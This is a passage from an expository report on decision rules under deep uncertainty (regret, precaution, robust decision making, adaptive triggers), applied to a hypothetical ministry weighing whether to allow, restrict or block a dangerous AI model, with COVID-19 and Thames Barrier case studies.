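The replies dispute particular steps. Gilboa and colleagues argue against completeness by imagining a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard either word must say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. She could answer 50 percent, or any other number, without contradicting herself, but her answer would be arbitrary. They think it is more reasonable for her to say "I don't know" and refuse to compare options that depend on the answer.

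A person who refuses to compare the options still has to act, and usually falls back on a default. Doctors follow common practice unless they have good reason to depart from it. Gilboa and colleagues also discuss a US administration deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons, where the natural default is peace. The ministry's default is less obvious because it depends on the law. Doing nothing means Allow if developers can release models freely, and Block if they need a licence. Falling back on the default would leave the decision to whoever wrote the law, probably before anyone had thought of this case.

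Ellsberg's bettors violate the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets should not depend on an outcome where both pay the same. If the ball is yellow, bets on red and blue both lose, while bets on "not red" and "not blue" both win. Anyone who prefers red to blue should therefore prefer "not blue" to "not red", but many people who prefer red to blue also prefer "not red" to "not blue". Binmore (2017) compares the arguments over this principle to the long dispute over Euclid's parallel postulate. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives up the principle to allow for caution, which its supporters accept is a real drawback.

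Gilboa and colleagues also argue that meeting Savage's conditions is not enough for rationality. A smoker who is certain that smoking is harmless can meet them all, and so can a ministry that puts the chance that each capability claim is true at 0.1 percent and always chooses Allow. The conditions require consistent choices but allow beliefs that do not fit the evidence. In their view, there may be no perfectly rational choice in such cases, only a compromise between consistency and well-grounded beliefs.

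In the worked example, the ministry should say which probabilities would justify its choice, as the Bayesian argues, but the critics are right that it should not invent a precise one. It can meet both demands because it only has to defend a range. That would be harder if the credible estimates clustered around a dividing line, for example if they ran from 3 to 12 percent.

### When deleting an option changes the choice

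The regret rule has a well-known flaw. Removing an option that the rule would not choose can change its choice between the remaining options. Suppose the government's lawyers tell the ministry that it may not permit a full release. This removes Allow, which the rule would not have chosen anyway. But if the claim is overstated, the best remaining option is now Restrict, with a loss of 5.

| | Claim true | Claim overstated | Largest regret |
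|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Block | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Without Allow, Block's regret falls from 25 to 20, because it is now measured against Restrict. Restrict had a clear lead but now ties with Block. With slightly different figures, removing Allow would reverse the order. If Restrict lost 6 points on an overstated claim instead of 5, it would still win with Allow on the list, with a regret of 20 against Block's 25, but without Allow it would lose because Block's regret would fall to 19.

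Each option does the same harm to hospitals and customers whether or not a full release was ever available. It is still reasonable to say that regret should depend on what was possible, so that Block deprives customers of less if they could never have had a full release. The flaw also lets whoever draws up the list of options influence the choice. An official who wanted Block could leave Allow off as unrealistic, and few people would notice that this mattered. Wald's rule and expected loss do not have this problem, since removing one option does not change the others' scores. Officials who use regret should run the calculation with and without the options they have already ruled out.

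Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that before any of the four rules can be used, someone has to prepare the table by listing the options and dividing the possible situations into states. Using only a few broad states, Helgeson notes, makes it easier to judge how probable each one is but harder to say what would happen in it. For example, "Claim true" covers both a model that helps a dozen attackers and one that helps thousands, and the figure of 100 for Allow stands for both.

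### The precautionary principle

Many officials would turn to the precautionary principle before any of these rules. In ordinary speech it means "better safe than sorry", but the official versions differ greatly in strength.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This would let the ministry restrict the model before anyone had proved the claim, but would not oblige it to. The stronger Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for precautionary measures once an activity raises threats of harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

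*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes four versions of the principle, taken from the lawyer Richard Stewart. The mildest only stops regulators from using uncertainty as an excuse not to act. Another requires a margin of safety, which for AI might mean releasing a weaker model. A third requires the best available protective technology, and the strictest prohibits the activity. Under the last two, a company can avoid the requirement by showing that there is no appreciable risk.

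The strict version could discourage private disclosure. Its supporters had in mind a company that calls its product safe while others doubt it. In the worked example, the company itself says its product is dangerous, so it can hardly prove the opposite, and the rule automatically leads to Block. A developer that kept quiet about an equally dangerous model would not be asked for that proof.

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible, even obvious. He rejects the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He argues that the strong version forbids every option, because every option creates some risk. Allowing an AI model may give attackers a weapon, blocking it may leave hospitals without a tool that would have found the security flaws in their software, and restricting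 it carries some of both risks.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, so the harm from a new model is more vivid to them than the benefits they would miss without it. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

Whether his objection holds depends on the limit the ministry sets. Suppose it forbids any option that could lose a set number of points or more. In the table, a limit of 25 or lower rules out all three options, which is the paralysis that Sunstein describes. A limit above 25 and up to 30 leaves only Block, and a limit above 30 and up to 100 leaves Restrict and Block. The principle can therefore guide a choice if it applies only to sufficiently serious harms, but somebody has to decide how serious a harm must be.

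In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that decision makers should use Wald's rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. They must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care little about doing better than the minimum the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes they consider must be realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out these conditions.

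The worked example meets these conditions only in part. The ministry has no reliable probabilities, and the threat is at least credible. Allow could end in a disaster that most people would call unacceptable. But Restrict could lose 30 points, which is hard to call unacceptable if Block's loss of 25 is acceptable. The ministry also has reason to care about losing less than 25, since Restrict would lose only 5 if the claim were overstated. So Gardiner's principle gives good grounds for ruling out Allow but only weak grounds for preferring Block to Restrict. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his account, arguing that precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

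Daniel Steel uses history to defend precaution. He argues that when a serious kind of error keeps recurring, people should look for a way to correct it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found many cases where regulators responded late to a hazard and lasting harm followed. He also found that in many supposed cases of too much precaution, governments had not regulated at all, and where they had, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. He thinks delay is more common because it often brings short-term profit to an influential party, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away or in the future.

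Steel provides decent evidence that regulators in health and the environment have tended to act too late. This probably applies to AI when an employee or outside researcher reports a danger that the developer denies, since the developer profits from delay. It applies less well when the developer raises the alarm itself. Steel's evidence also favours small, reversible measures over bans, because those measures are the ones that turned out to cost little.

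Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the burden of proof that Sunstein attacks, arguing that it requires firms to research the risks of their products. This benefit applies to AI developers, who can test their models far more easily than officials can, but only if a developer could produce evidence that would satisfy the ministry.

People who agree on precaution can still disagree about which decision rule to use. The encyclopedia recounts an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might not work, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson puts the loss of the lake at 12 and the harm from the chemical at 5. The worst loss is 17 with the chemical and 12 without, so Wald's rule, which minimises the worst loss, favours leaving it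 out. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without, so Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret, favours adding it. Hansson thinks Wald's answer is the precautionary one. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution.

### What decision theorists recommend to governments

*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger et al., 2020) applies several of these rules to a simplified decision about how long to close schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses three models of the disease. The first assumes that COVID-19 spreads like influenza, mostly between children, and the best closure is 20 weeks. The second is based on earlier coronaviruses, which children rarely passed to each other, and the best choice is to keep schools open. The third assumes that closing schools helps at first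 but less and less over time, and the best closure is 10 weeks.

| Rule | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with each model equally likely | 10 weeks |
| Average over the models, with a penalty for disagreement between them | 12 weeks |
| Range of probabilities | 13 weeks |
| Worst case | 20 weeks |

The evidence was the same in every row, so the whole difference between 10 and 20 weeks comes from the attitude to uncertainty. Scientists cannot settle which attitude a government should take, and that choice is easy to hide in a technical recommendation.

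Berger and colleagues suggest that officials decide as they normally do, then check whether any formal rule would justify the decision, and reconsider if none would. They do not recommend a particular rule. They also want a decision analyst to advise officials alongside the scientists. In the worked example, the analyst could point out that a minister who wants Block is either acting on the worst case or treating the claim as more likely true than not, and could ask which.

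They also want advisers to report three kinds of uncertainty separately: chance outcomes within a model, disagreement between models, and the possibility that all the models are wrong. This leaves a record that officials can show to a later inquiry. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021, and according to a university press release about it, *Navigating uncertainty* (2021), this openness also prevents single self-described experts from having too much influence. That danger is acute with a private disclosure, where the only expert present may work for the developer. In Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, Lars Peter Hansen, a co-author of the paper, warns policymakers against relying on one model, perhaps because it supports what they already wanted to do.

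Manski shares their concern for openness. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* he complains that people acknowledged the uncertainties about the pandemic but did not measure them well. His more distinctive advice is to diversify. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), he argues that a government choosing between an old policy and a new one should consider how many people to put under each. If a health service does not know which of two drugs is better, it can give each drug to some patients, much as an investor buys more than one share. It then avoids giving everybody the worse drug and finds out which one works.

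Suppose eight developers report the same capability in similar models, and the claims are either all true or all overstated. If the ministry chooses Restrict for all eight, its maximum regret is 20 points per model. If it chooses Restrict for five and Block for three, its regret is 12.5 points per model either way, and no other split has a smaller maximum regret.

The argument assumes that what happens with one model does not affect the others, which is roughly true of patients taking different drugs but much less true of attack tools. A criminal who steals an account for one of the five restricted models can attack hospitals anywhere, so blocking the other three may prevent far less than three-eighths of the harm. The three blocked developers would also object that the ministry had treated identical cases differently. Manski's answer to such complaints is that everyone had the same chance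 beforehand, which might not satisfy a court. Diversification makes more sense for decisions whose effects stay local, such as which hospitals get early access to the model for defence.

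## Robust decision making

The ministry in the worked example is as unsure of the losses as it is of the probability. The 100 points for Allow represent damage that nobody has seen, and a hospital's security chief may estimate that damage to be far higher or lower than the developer does.

*Robust decision making* is a method for comparing options when this much is in dispute. Analysts test each option under many combinations of assumptions, look for one that does acceptably under most of them, and find out where it fails. Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, a US policy research organisation, for about a decade before their 2003 book. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

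Robust decision making starts with the options and looks for the assumptions under which each would be a mistake. A conventional analysis works out the best option from agreed probabilities, so it may never produce a recommendation if the parties cannot agree on them. With robust decision making, people who expect different futures can sometimes accept the same option for different reasons.

### Framing the decision

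Lempert and colleagues sort what the parties know under four headings, which they abbreviate to XLRM. The worked example fits them as follows.

- *Uncertainties* (X) are things outside the decision-maker's control that may affect the result. The ministry has two: the chance that the claim is true, and the damage that a full release would do if it is.
- *Levers* (L) are the actions available, here Allow, Restrict and Block.
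- *Relationships* (R) link actions and uncertainties to results. A large study needs a computer simulation for this, but the ministry can use the expected-loss formula.
- *Measures* (M) are the standards by which the parties judge results. Here the measure is regret.

A *future* is one set of values for the uncertainties. Analysts calculate each option's performance and regret in every future, identify the conditions under which the option fails, and try to improve it. They may repeat these steps several times.

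### Nine futures by hand

Suppose the chance that the claim is true could be 5, 20 or 60 percent, and the loss from Allow if it is true could be 20, 100 or 500. Combining these values gives nine futures. As in the original table, Restrict loses 30 percent as much as Allow when the claim is true, and Block loses 10 percent as much. If the claim is overstated, the losses stay at 0 for Allow, 5 for Restrict and 25 for Block.

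In the future with a 60 percent chance and a loss of 500, the expected loss is 0.6 × 500 = 300 for Allow, 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 5 = 92 for Restrict, and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 for Block. Block has the lowest expected loss, so the regret is 52 for Restrict and 260 for Allow. These regrets are differences in expected loss, whereas those in the previous section were differences in loss once the truth was known.

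The table gives each option's expected loss, with its regret in brackets.

| Chance that the claim is true | Loss from Allow if true | Allow | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 (0) | 5.05 (4.05) | 23.85 (22.85) |
| 5% | 100 | 5 (0) | 6.25 (1.25) | 24.25 (19.25) |
| 5% | 500 | 25 (12.75) | 12.25 (0) | 26.25 (14) |
| 20% | 20 | 4 (0) | 5.2 (1.2) | 20.4 (16.4) |
| 20% | 100 | 20 (10) | 10 (0) | 22 (12) |
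| 20% | 500 | 100 (70) | 34 (4) | 30 (0) |
| 60% | 20 | 12 (6.4) | 5.6 (0) | 11.2 (5.6) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (44) | 20 (4) | 16 (0) |
| 60% | 500 | 300 (260) | 92 (52) | 40 (0) |

Each option is best in exactly three futures, so counting those futures would not help the ministry choose. The options differ much more in how well they perform in the futures where they are not best.

| | Allow | Restrict | Block |
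|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which it is within 5 points of the best | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Average regret | 44.8 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Largest regret | 260 | 52 | 22.85 |

Restrict is nearly as good as the best option in eight out of nine futures. But a ministry that wanted to minimize its maximum regret would choose Block, whose maximum regret is about 23 points, compared with 52 for Restrict.

### Choosing the criterion

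The two criteria disagree only because of one future, in which the chance is 60 percent and the loss is 500. Without it, Restrict's largest regret would be about 4 and both criteria would favour Restrict. Lempert and colleagues warn that minimising the maximum regret can be too sensitive to unlikely extremes, and they prefer options that do reasonably well over a wide range of futures.

Counting acceptable futures has the opposite fault, because it ignores how badly an option does in the futures where it is unacceptable. If the loss in that corner were 5,000 instead of 500, Restrict's regret there would be 592, but Restrict would still be acceptable in eight of the nine futures.

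The 5-point margin is also a choice, but the result does not depend much on it. Restrict is acceptable in more futures than either other option for any margin from about 1 to about 19 points. With a margin of 23 points, Block is acceptable in all nine futures.

The ministry's choice between the criteria should depend on whether it could recover from the worst case. A loss of 52 points is reasonable to accept in return for doing well in almost every other future if the country could recover from it within a year. The minister would need a good reason to accept the same loss if the points represented deaths in hospitals across the country. Officials should show the minister both results and the future that accounts for the difference, because a single score for each option would hide that future.

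### Finding where an option fails

A computer study may involve thousands of futures, too many for anyone to inspect, so analysts use software to search the results for a simple description of the futures in which an option does badly, such as "demand grows by more than 3 percent a year and the new plant opens late". RAND analysts call this *scenario discovery*. Each party can then say how seriously it takes that description, which gives them something specific to argue about.

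The table of nine futures shows that Restrict can fail, and the formula shows more exactly when. Restrict loses at most 5 points more than Allow, and only when the claim is overstated, so it can fail only by comparison with Block. Restrict loses more than Block by 20 percent of the damage from a full release if the claim is true, and loses 20 points less than Block if the claim is overstated. On average, Restrict is more than 5 points worse than Block when the chance that the claim is true exceeds 25 ÷ (0.2 × damage + 20).

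| Loss from Allow if the claim is true | Restrict fails if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | never |
| 100 | 62% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 500 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 11% |

Restrict's result of passing in eight out of nine futures looks better than it should, because Restrict passes in the future with a 20 percent chance and a loss of 500 but would have failed if the chance were 22 percent.

The ministry can also use this to decide what to find out first. If the damage would be about 100, advisers who say 5 percent and advisers who say 60 percent can both accept Restrict, so the ministry can settle their dispute later. If the damage would be about 500, the difference between 15 and 30 percent matters. Officials should therefore spend the first days asking hospitals and grid operators how bad an attack would be.

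### Revising the option

Once analysts know where an option fails, they look for a change that would help there without doing much harm elsewhere. Suppose the ministry considers a tighter version of Restrict, which admits only hospitals, grid operators and the companies that write their software. Attackers could get hold of fewer accounts, so this version incurs 15 percent of the damage from a full release instead of 30. More customers are denied access, so it loses 10 points instead of 5 if the claim is overstated.

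In the worst future, the tighter version has an expected loss of 49, compared with 92 for ordinary Restrict and 40 for Block. Its largest regret in any future is 9. The tighter version and ordinary Restrict are each within 5 points of the best option in six futures. Ordinary Restrict's count fell from eight because regret is measured against the best available option, and the options now include the tighter version. The ministry would probably prefer the tighter version if the people who would run the vetting think they can make it work.

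Lempert and colleagues went through several such rounds in their own demonstration on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found no fixed level of effort that did well across the range of futures. They then tried a policy of meeting environmental milestones within ten years, searched for the future in which it did worst, and revised it so that the milestones could be relaxed if costs rose too high. Finally, they asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the revised policy against them. Most of the robust policies they describe also change over time as new information arrives.

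### Reopening California

During the COVID-19 pandemic, California tied its restrictions to case numbers. A county could leave the strictest tier only if it had fewer than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people and a low enough share of positive tests. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) used robust decision making to test whether fixed thresholds like these were a good idea.

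The researchers compared 78 rules for tightening and loosening restrictions on a six-level scale, from open schools and businesses to a stay-at-home order. Each rule had a "level of caution", which set how quickly restrictions rose as infections spread. Some rules kept this level constant, and others lowered it on a fixed date or gradually as more people were vaccinated. California's threshold corresponded to a caution level of about 5, and they used a constant level of 6 as their baseline.

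They used an existing RAND model of the epidemic and separated two kinds of uncertainty. For quantities the 2020 data could inform, such as death rates, they drew 100 sets of values that fitted California's record. For quantities the data could not inform, including how well vaccines prevented transmission and how people would behave after vaccination, they drew 200 combinations from the plausible ranges. Combining the two gave 20,000 futures, and running all 78 rules in each took 1.56 million simulations.

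The study calculated regret separately for deaths and for days under restrictions. It then compared the rules by their 75th-percentile regret, the level that a rule's regret stays at or below in three-quarters of the futures. The table shows five of the rules.

| Rule | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant caution of 24 | 0 | 252 |
| Constant caution of 6 (baseline) | 12 | 238 |
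| Caution of 24, cut to a tenth on July 4, 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| Caution of 6, halved on March 10, 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| Constant caution of 0.5 | 93 | 73 |

The third rule beats the baseline on both measures. People who care mostly about deaths and people who care mostly about open schools should both prefer it, without having to decide how many days of closure one death is worth. Almost every constant rule, apart from the very strictest and loosest, did worse on both measures than a rule that started strict and relaxed later. Relaxing early from a moderate start did badly because it doubled the regret in deaths to save 27 days.

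A ministry can score its options on separate measures, as analysts do in robust decision making. Officials who disagree about how to weigh attacks on hospitals against a developer's lost sales could score each separately and first discard any option that is worse than another on both.

The 75th percentile is more questionable because it leaves out the worst quarter of the futures, here 5,000 of them. In the nine-future example, Restrict's 75th-percentile regret is 4 and Block's is 16.4, so this criterion would favour Restrict and hide the corner where it fails. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues report that a different percentile can change the ranking of the rules, but that constant rules still lose. They attribute that result to their model's structure, in which the most vulnerable people are vaccinated first, so restrictions save fewer lives over time. Their count of days also treats a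 mild restriction the same as a stay-at-home order.

### Proposals for AI

Most proposals to use the method for AI concern general preparedness rather than a single capability claim. Two posts on the LessWrong forum, *Rebooting AI Governance* and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, recommend it to people who work on AI policy. The second suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that work in nearly all of them, instead of preparing at length for the few most likely ones.

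*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers' published safety policies. These policies set out what a company will do when its model reaches a dangerous level of ability, such as withholding the model until better safeguards are ready. Mengesha objects that they are almost entirely about prevention, deal with one hazard at a time and bind only the company that wrote them. Nobody has worked out what hospitals, cloud providers, agencies and rival developers would do together if prevention failed.

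Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" as a remedy. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in advance, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha admits that firms could file plans they didn't intend to follow, that the library could miss the scenario that mattered, and that a full set of plans could make everyone overconfident.

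The registry would help a ministry that receives a private disclosure, because the ministry would already know which hospitals could repair their systems in four weeks. But the paper reflects the outlook of robust decision making more than its procedure, since it does not test any options against different possible futures.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closer to doing that. They assembled 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. The scenarios in each group differ in features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated things a government might need to be able to do, such as halting a model's deployment, by whether each would help in a given scenario, whether anything could replace it, and what side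 effects it would have.

Under most of the decision rules the team tried, the same two abilities ranked at or near the top: mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing a model's deployment ranked first, helping in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions helped in only 4 percent. If the general pattern holds, a government could start preparing before settling its attitude to risk. But the evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, mostly by its own judgement, and none more than twice.

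*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives similar advice about forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and the report recommends that governments take the same approach to AI.

### Months of modelling, days to decide

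The California study shows how serious the problem of time is, because a ministry with four weeks, or a weekend, to decide could not have waited for it. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues started with a working model of the epidemic, yet the first version of their paper is dated April 26, 2021, four months after the end of the data they fitted it to. By then, one of the dates on which their rules would have relaxed restrictions, March 10, had passed. The state had been running its plan since the previous year, and RAND's *Reopening Under Uncertainty* says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier analysis had set out to stress-test it.

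It could, however, do the nine-future calculation in an afternoon. People tested plans against several futures long before they had computers. Lempert and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, when US officials probed one another's proposals with "what if" questions. They also cite research finding that this method is limited because people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three main factors and about six steps. A small table on paper lets officials consider a little more than that and records which assumptions they tried.

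The ministry can also do most of the work before any disclosure, because the options, the formula and the likely range of damage from an attack on hospitals do not depend on which developer comes forward. After a disclosure, officials would need to add only new information, such as the developer's evidence and how close its rivals are.

The short version cannot describe well how events would unfold. The formula reduces the damage to one number, but the real damage would depend on how quickly hospitals repaired their systems, when a rival released a similar model and whether attackers noticed. A simulation might reveal that Restrict works well for six weeks and badly after that, which no version of the nine-future table would show.

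Secrecy is a further difficulty, which more time would not remove. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, expects experts and the people affected to work out a robust policy together. When a disclosure is private, most of those people may not know there is a decision to make. The ministry could still consult a few hospital and grid managers in confidence, or ask them about an invented case like this one.

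### Who chooses the futures

Choosing a list of futures involves a judgement about probability, even though the method's supporters present it as a way to decide without agreed probabilities. Reporting that Restrict succeeds in eight of nine futures invites the reader to treat all nine as equally important. If an official adds a fourth level of damage, 1,000, to the other three, Restrict is acceptable in nine of the twelve futures and Block in five, so Restrict still leads on that count. But Restrict's average regret rises to 16.9 and Block's falls to 8.3, so changing only the list reverses the ranking by average regret.

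Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. In their own work, they try to avoid this by stating in advance which features of the scenarios they will vary and covering every combination. They concede that this exposes the bias but doesn't remove it. If the scenarios are left unweighted, the mix of scenarios still determines how much each threat counts, and weighting them requires the predictions they wanted to avoid.

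One partial answer from Lempert and colleagues is to make the list of futures as varied as possible and keep any that the evidence does not rule out. They would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters. They give the example of 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmission and another predicted a three-hour working day. Readers at the time could not have told which was right.

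That advice is sound for finding an option's weak points, but it is dangerous when options are judged by their largest regret, because one far-fetched future can then determine the decision. A discloser who wanted the government to choose Block would only have to get a catastrophic enough case onto the list of futures.

Robust decision making can also bring in probabilities at the end, to find how far they would have to move before the conclusion changed. In the worst of the original nine futures, the claim is probably true and the danger is five times the original estimate. If all nine are equally likely, that future has a probability of about 11 percent, and Restrict has a lower average regret than Block. If the other eight stay equally likely among themselves, Block has the lower average regret once the worst future's probability passes about 15 percent. Officials then only have to judge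 whether that probability is above or below about 15 percent. Since 11 is close to 15, they should not tell the minister that Restrict is clearly the safer choice.

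## Adaptive policies and triggers set in advance

Restrict failed in only one of the nine futures, and the ministry does not have to decide now whether it is in that one. It can start with Restrict, write down what evidence would make it switch, and watch for that evidence. A plan like this is an *adaptive policy*. A *trigger* is an observable event or value, fixed in advance, at which the policy changes, such as California's limit on new COVID-19 cases.

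Governments already revise their policies, usually after something has gone wrong. If officials set the trigger for a revision before they know whose product it will affect, it is harder for anyone to persuade them to drop it later. They also find out early what changing the policy would require.

### Signposts, triggers and tipping points

Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed a method called *adaptive policymaking* in 2001. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe it in five steps:

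1. Officials state their aims and the limits they work under.
2. They put together a basic plan and say what would count as success.
3. They strengthen the plan against foreseeable trouble, for example by hedging against harms that may or may not occur.
4. They choose *signposts*, the information they will track, and set a trigger for each.
5. They prepare a response to each trigger, which may be a small correction or a complete rethink.

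The ministry's basic plan is Restrict. To strengthen it, officials could ask large hospitals to start repairs now, in case an attacker steals a vetted account. They could use test results and reports of attacks as signposts. They could also draft the order for Block and the announcement for Allow before they need either.

Haasnoot and colleagues combine this with a second method, built around the *tipping point*, the condition under which an action no longer meets its aims. When it arrives depends on how the future turns out, so planners estimate a range of dates. They then draw the possible sequences of actions in the style of a metro map, where each line is an action and each interchange is a chance to switch to another. In the paper's invented example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would meet them for about five more years before planners had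 to switch again. Actions A and D would meet them for a century in every scenario, and Action C in every scenario but one.

The map also shows which moves are impossible. The ministry can go from Restrict to Block or Allow. But if Allow lets the developer publish the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, the ministry cannot return to Restrict.

There is little evidence that adaptive plans turn out better than fixed ones. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on water supply in the Dutch Rhine delta, using many simplifying assumptions. They quote an older warning that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works without a parallel plan to compare it with. A plan for London's flood defences has been running since 2012, long enough to show how triggers work in practice.

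### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency closes it when it expects a tide to spill over the walls upstream. Nobody knows how fast sea levels will rise over a century, so the agency's plan ties each upgrade to a threshold. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists three of these thresholds. The river has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the water levels listed in any year.

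| Threshold | Work to finish before the river reaches it |
|---|---|
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls upstream by half a metre |
| A water level of 5.24 metres at Southend | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 to 0.6 metres |
| A water level of 6.5 metres at the barrier | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream defences again |

More than 50 closures a year would leave engineers too little time to maintain the Thames Barrier. The Environment Agency already records every closure, so this signpost takes almost no extra work to track, but the count varies widely from year to year. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, the barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. It had closed more than ten times in only two other years since 1982, and the review found no statistically significant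 upward trend. A trigger based on a single year would have set off a large building programme because of one stormy winter. A multi-year average avoids that mistake, but it would confirm a real increase only after several years of too many closures.

The agency therefore relies on forecasts of when the river will reach a threshold. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates closures under different sea levels, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flows. The model's results helped to bring the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, although average closures were still far below 50.

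The time that each upgrade takes matters as much as the threshold. The Environment Agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream walls, up from 5, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for deciding the Thames Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, because a replacement has to be working by 2070. Until it decides, it wants to secure land for every option, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The agency changes the dates as projections change, but it has kept the required wall heights.

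Even these dates may be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. Replacing it could cost at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. The current schedule allows thirty years from choosing an option to having it in operation. If a new barrier still takes that long, the government would have to choose one between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would come ten to twenty years too late.

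### Triggers for the worked example

The ministry starts at Restrict and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the claim is true, or odds of 1 to 4. If the ministry wants the lowest expected loss, it would keep Restrict until the odds reach one of two tipping points. Block becomes as good as Restrict at odds of 1 to 1, and Allow does at 1 to 14.

The starting odds that the claim is true are 1 to 4. Evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is overstated raises the odds to 1 to 1 and moves the policy to Block. Evidence 3.5 times as likely if the claim is overstated as if it is true lowers the odds to 1 to 14 and moves the policy to Allow. The options tie at exactly these odds, and the ministry has decided to switch on a tie.

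The ratios depend on the starting estimate, so officials should write that down too.

| Starting chance that the claim is true | Ratio needed for Block | Ratio needed for Allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6 |

Nobody can observe a likelihood ratio directly. The ministry has to choose events and estimate how likely each would be in both states.

Suppose CAISI, as an independent tester, tries to repeat the developer's result on a simulated hospital network. It would succeed 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is overstated, perhaps because the simulated network is easier to break into than a real one. Success would raise the chance that the claim is true from 20 to 50 percent, and the ministry would move to Block. Failure would lower it to about 6 percent, and the ministry would move to Allow. If the test were right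 only 70 percent of the time, success would raise the chance to 37 percent and failure would lower it to 10 percent, so the ministry would stay at Restrict either way.

**A real incident.** Suppose that under Restrict, investectors have a 20 percent chance each month of tracing a hospital attack to the model if the claim is true, and a 2 percent chance if it is overstated, because investigators sometimes make mistakes. A traced attack has a ratio of 10 and raises the ministry's estimate from 20 to 71 percent. A month without one lowers it only to 17 percent, and the ministry would need seven such months in a row to reach Allow. An incident is therefore a good reason to tighten the policy, but it comes only after somebody has attacked a hospital. Officials would do better to track failed attempts as well.

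**The same ability in freely available models.** If anyone can download a model that does the same thing, the developer's claim becomes more believable, because it is clearly possible. But Restrict and Block also become less useful. Suppose the discovery raises the chance that the claim is true from 20 to 30 percent, and raises the loss from Restrict or Block, if the claim is true, to 90. The expected losses are 30 for Allow, 30.5 for Restrict and 44.5 for Block. Allow is now slightly better than Restrict, even though the claim is more likely to be true. A trigger based only on the probability would not reflect this change, much as pandemic alert criteria based on how far a disease has spread can fail to reflect how mild it is.

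Two testers who use the same simulated network may both be wrong for the same reason, so the ministry could not simply multiply their ratios.

### If-then commitments

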